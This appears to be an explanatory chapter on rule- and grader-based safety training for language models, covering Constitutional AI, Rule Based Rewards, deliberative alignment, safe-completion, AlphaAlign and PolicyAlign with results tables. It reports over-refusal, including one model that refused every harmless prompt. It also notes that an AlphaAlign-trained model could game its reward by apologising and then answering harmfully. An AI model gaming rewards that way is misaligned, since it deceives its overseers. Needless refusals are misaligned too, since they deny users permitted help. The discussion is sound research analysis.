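Choosing a smaller set of examples saves training time, but someone still has to write or label a response for each one. Developers can avoid much of that work by writing rules for how the model should behave and having a second language model, often called a grader, judge new responses against them. The grader's judgments replace labelled pairs as the training signal. When the policy changes, developers edit the rules instead of paying people to relabel thousands of responses.

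### Constitutional AI

The best-known early version is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which trained a model to be harmless without any human labels for harm. It used roughly ten written principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples to show the model how to apply them.

The first stage produces supervised examples. A helpful-only model answers a harmful prompt, usually in a harmful way. The team then asks the same model to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and to rewrite it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. In its critique, the model says this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its rewritten answer advises against the idea. The team repeats these steps with randomly chosen principles, then fine-tunes a pretrained model on the final versions.

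The second stage still uses preference pairs, but a model labels them. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a grader picks the one that better fits a principle. Bai and colleagues mixed these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning. Both responses to a harmful prompt come from the same model, so the reward model can't predict the label from which model wrote each response.

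Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human harm labels, at the same level of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. This instruction favoured the new method, which was designed to reduce evasiveness. The older models had learned to be evasive because the crowdworkers who labelled their training data rewarded evasive responses.

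Training without the labels still required prompts. The harmful ones came from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming, including the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected.

### Rules as yes-or-no questions

Some of the principles were very general. An instruction to choose the less harmful response, for example, leaves the grader to decide what counts as harm. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) replaced such instructions with propositions, which are simple statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". Rules state which propositions should be true for each kind of request. A request for help with a crime calls for a brief apology and a refusal, while a message about self-harm calls for a more sympathetic reply.

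The grader is a helpful-only model that answers yes or no to each proposition. Its probability of answering yes becomes a feature φ_i, and a weighted sum of the features is added to the ordinary reward:

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here p is the prompt, c the response, and R_rm the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To fit the weights w_i, the team generated four responses to each prompt. For a prompt that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer. Whenever the rules rank response a above response b, the fitting loss is

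$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(p,b)-R_{\text{total}}(p,a)\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once a scores at least one point more than b. The following scores are invented.

| Response | Reward model | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | +1.5 for refusing | 2.5 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.2 | +1.5 for refusing, −1.0 for judging | 1.7 |
| Harmful answer | 2.0 | −2.0 for harmful content | 0.0 |

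The reward model alone would rank the harmful answer first. The rules reverse the order, but the polite refusal leads the judgmental one by only 0.8, which leaves a loss of 0.2. Raising the penalty for being judgmental from 1.0 to 1.2 removes that loss.

Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 safety prompts, some of them harmless. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions. For comparison, experienced annotators rated four responses to each of the same prompts and supplied an ideal response. These annotators' data made up about 3% of the supervised data and 1% of the reward-model data, so the rules replaced only a small part of the pipeline's human data.

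The table shows how human reviewers judged the finished models. F1 combines the two rates, as in the earlier comparison of small datasets.

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human-labelled data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules and grader | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training with rules best balanced safety against needless refusals, but training on human data produced the safest model. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chats, the model trained with rules gave unsafe responses 4.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the one trained on human data. With Llama Guard 2 as a separate judge, the rates were 4.8% and 1.2%. A developer who considers a harmful answer much worse than a needless refusal might therefore choose the human data.

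The human data was also imbalanced, and the first model trained on it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Only about a third of the harmless training prompts had a refusal among their low-rated responses, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The team added bad refusals by hand and trained again to get the results in the table. The imbalance had affected the whole model even though safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons.

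When the team cut the human data to 518 responses, to match the labelling used for the rules, a medium-sized model had an F1 of 81.5. With the rules, the same model scored 94.1. The comparison is approximate because the annotators differed.

### Reasoning over the policy

Rule Based Rewards keeps the policy outside the model, in the reward. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the policy to the model itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it works:

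1. The developer adds the relevant safety policy to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model works through the policy, decides whether to comply and writes an answer.
3. A judge model that can also see the policy discards unsafe answers.
4. The developer removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.

The model must then reproduce reasoning about a policy it can no longer see, so it has to learn the policy's content. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward for correctly complying or refusing.

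This means people don't have to write the refusals or the reasoning behind them, but the developer still needs prompts that raise the difficult questions in the policy. If the policy changes, the developer also has to generate new examples and retrain the model, because it was trained on the old version.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

A model trained to choose between complying and refusing can be too sensitive to a request's wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

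Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, addresses this by grading what the model writes. The supervised examples now include a middle option between a full answer and a refusal, which gives general information without dangerous detail. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

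$$r=h\,s$$

Suppose that detailed instructions for a weapon score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that offers a safe alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards the most helpful response that the policy allows.

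The team tested this by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same amount of safety training and the same non-safety data. Human reviewers compared the two versions' responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illegal activity, some of them harmless. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

| Result | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
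|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Safe-completion training also reduced the number of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, by a third in the controlled comparison and by half from o3 to GPT-5. The reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy, so their ratings don't depend on the text that guided the training. The controlled comparison is the better evidence for the method because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

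In a larger test, with about 9,000 prompts graded by a model, the controlled safe-completion model was safer than the refusal model on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It was about as safe on openly malicious requests overall, but slightly less safe on those about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

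The gains in helpfulness on malicious requests partly reflect how responses were scored. On the grader's scale of 1 to 4, a hard refusal scores 1 and a response with only safety education scores 2. The controlled model gained more than one point on these requests, but adding a useful warning to each refusal would account for much of that.

The remaining failures also seem less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A simple attack success rate would not show this difference, because it counts a vague hint and a full set of instructions as the same failure.

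### Labels for prompts alone

A developer can use even less supervision by labelling only the prompts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, used reinforcement learning with no written policy and no example responses. The model had to reason about whether a request was safe and then answer or refuse. Its safety reward was

$$R_s=r_f V_f\;\pm\;r_a V_r$$

V_f is 1 if the output has the required structure, and V_r is 1 if the final answer is a refusal. The constants r_f and r_a set the size of each reward. The sign is plus for harmful prompts and minus for harmless ones, so a refusal raises the reward on harmful prompts and lowers it on harmless ones. A separate reward model encourages good answers to harmless prompts.

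The training set had 3,000 harmful prompts, half of them disguised, 3,000 harmless prompts, and XSTest. Training took fewer than 200 steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 44.4% to 0.2%. On WildGuardTest, which includes direct and disguised requests, the attack success rate fell from 27.1% to 0.3%.

Over-refusal fell in only two of the three chat models, although the paper's abstract says that the method reduces it. The share of harmless prompts handled correctly rose from about 89% to 91% for the two 3-billion-parameter models and fell from 96.3% to 93.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3.2 3B also scored 8.3 points lower on school mathematics.

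The method detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A model could therefore earn the reward by apologising and then giving the harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues used the same phrase search as the first step in scoring attacks, so their test could miss this failure too. They acknowledge that they did not explore better ways of detecting refusals.

### A policy that only the teacher sees

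PolicyAlign, which Wu and colleagues published in June 2026, uses a written policy but no grader during training. Once GPT-5.4 or a similar model has written the harmful prompts, the team makes two copies of the model being trained. The teacher sees the policy with each prompt, and the student sees only the prompt. The student writes a response ŷ, and training brings its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's at every step:

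$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,C,\hat y_{<t})\big)$$

Here x is the prompt and C is the policy. SafeSteer also trained a model to match an altered copy of itself, but that copy refused everything, while the teacher here can follow a detailed policy.

To choose the most useful of the generated prompts, the team compared how probable the student finds its own response y_S and the teacher's response y_T:

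$$s(x)=\bar\ell(y_S\mid x)-\bar\ell(y_T\mid x)$$

The bar denotes the average log-probability per token. A high score means the policy would change the model's behaviour a lot, so the team trained on the highest-scoring prompts.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of results give attack success rates. Fortress tests models with disguised requests about national security and public safety. The last column averages three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

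| Method | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest safe prompts answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 61.0% | 94.4% | 43.8 |
| Policy in every prompt, no training | 33.3% | 43.2% | 85.2% | 44.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on policy-based responses | 13.7% | 17.8% | 81.6% | 38.0 |
| AlphaAlign | 13.6% | 18.2% | 84.0% | 41.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a policy-based reward model | 13.2% | 16.4% | 82.0% | 43.6 |
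| PolicyAlign | 12.4% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 44.6 |

The four trained models differ by only a few points in attack success. PolicyAlign's clearer advantages are that it refuses fewer harmless prompts and, compared with supervised fine-tuning, loses less general ability. On the other two models in the main comparison, supervised fine-tuning had a slightly lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak than PolicyAlign. AlphaAlign looks much weaker here than in its own paper, though the test prompts and judge were different.

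The team applied the same method to professional rules for medicine, law and finance. On one set of harmful legal requests, the average harm score fell from 3.9 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is a large improvement, especially without expert-written responses, but an average of 2.1 means many responses still contained some harm.

### What still has to be collected

These methods use far fewer labelled responses, but still thousands of prompts. Rule Based Rewards used about 6,700 prompts and AlphaAlign about 6,450. PolicyAlign's general safety runs had 50 updates with 128 prompts each, or at most 6,400 different prompts.

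The choice of prompts also matters as much as it does for ordinary refusal data. When Wu and colleagues replaced their selected prompts with random ones, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 12.4% to 25.9%, above the 13.7% for supervised fine-tuning. In a separate test, resistance to attacks improved as the training set grew from 500 to 2,000 examples, with most of the gain in the first 1,000.

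A written policy also doesn't cover the ways people disguise harmful requests. It can define fraud precisely without mentioning that someone might ask about it in code or through a fictional character. A capable grader may recognise the fraud in a disguised request, but it can only correct responses to prompts that appear in training. Half of AlphaAlign's harmful prompts came from an existing collection of disguised requests, so other researchers had already done some of the work of finding disguises.

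When the grader misjudges a response, the model is trained on the wrong reward. In Rule Based Rewards, the graders' average accuracy on the propositions rose from 43.8% for the smallest to 74.8% for the second largest and 93.6% for the largest. Recognising an ideal response requires several correct judgements. If it requires five and the errors are independent, the largest grader would get all five right 72% of the time and the second largest 23%. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless prompts, although their safety stayed about the same.

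Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse because it trains the model to write more of the answers that the grader overrates. In the safe-completion reward, a harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 1 should earn 0. If the grader misses the harm and gives a safety score of 0.9, the answer earns 0.9, more than the 0.6 earned by the refusal with a safe alternative. A grader can repeat the same error throughout training, whereas an error in a fixed dataset affects only the pairs that contain it.

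Automatic labels for prompts can be wrong too. Mu and colleagues used a model to decide which prompts should get an answer, and only 85% of its decisions matched human labels. At that rate, people would have wanted the model to refuse about 430 of the 2,855 training prompts marked for an answer, and the rules would have rewarded it for answering them.

These errors are often easier to correct than errors in human data. When the team improved the grader's instructions for a proposition, the change applied to every response immediately, and refitting the weights took a few minutes on a laptop. Correcting a misunderstanding among annotators could mean discarding their labels and collecting new ones, and sometimes the team discovered the problem only after training.
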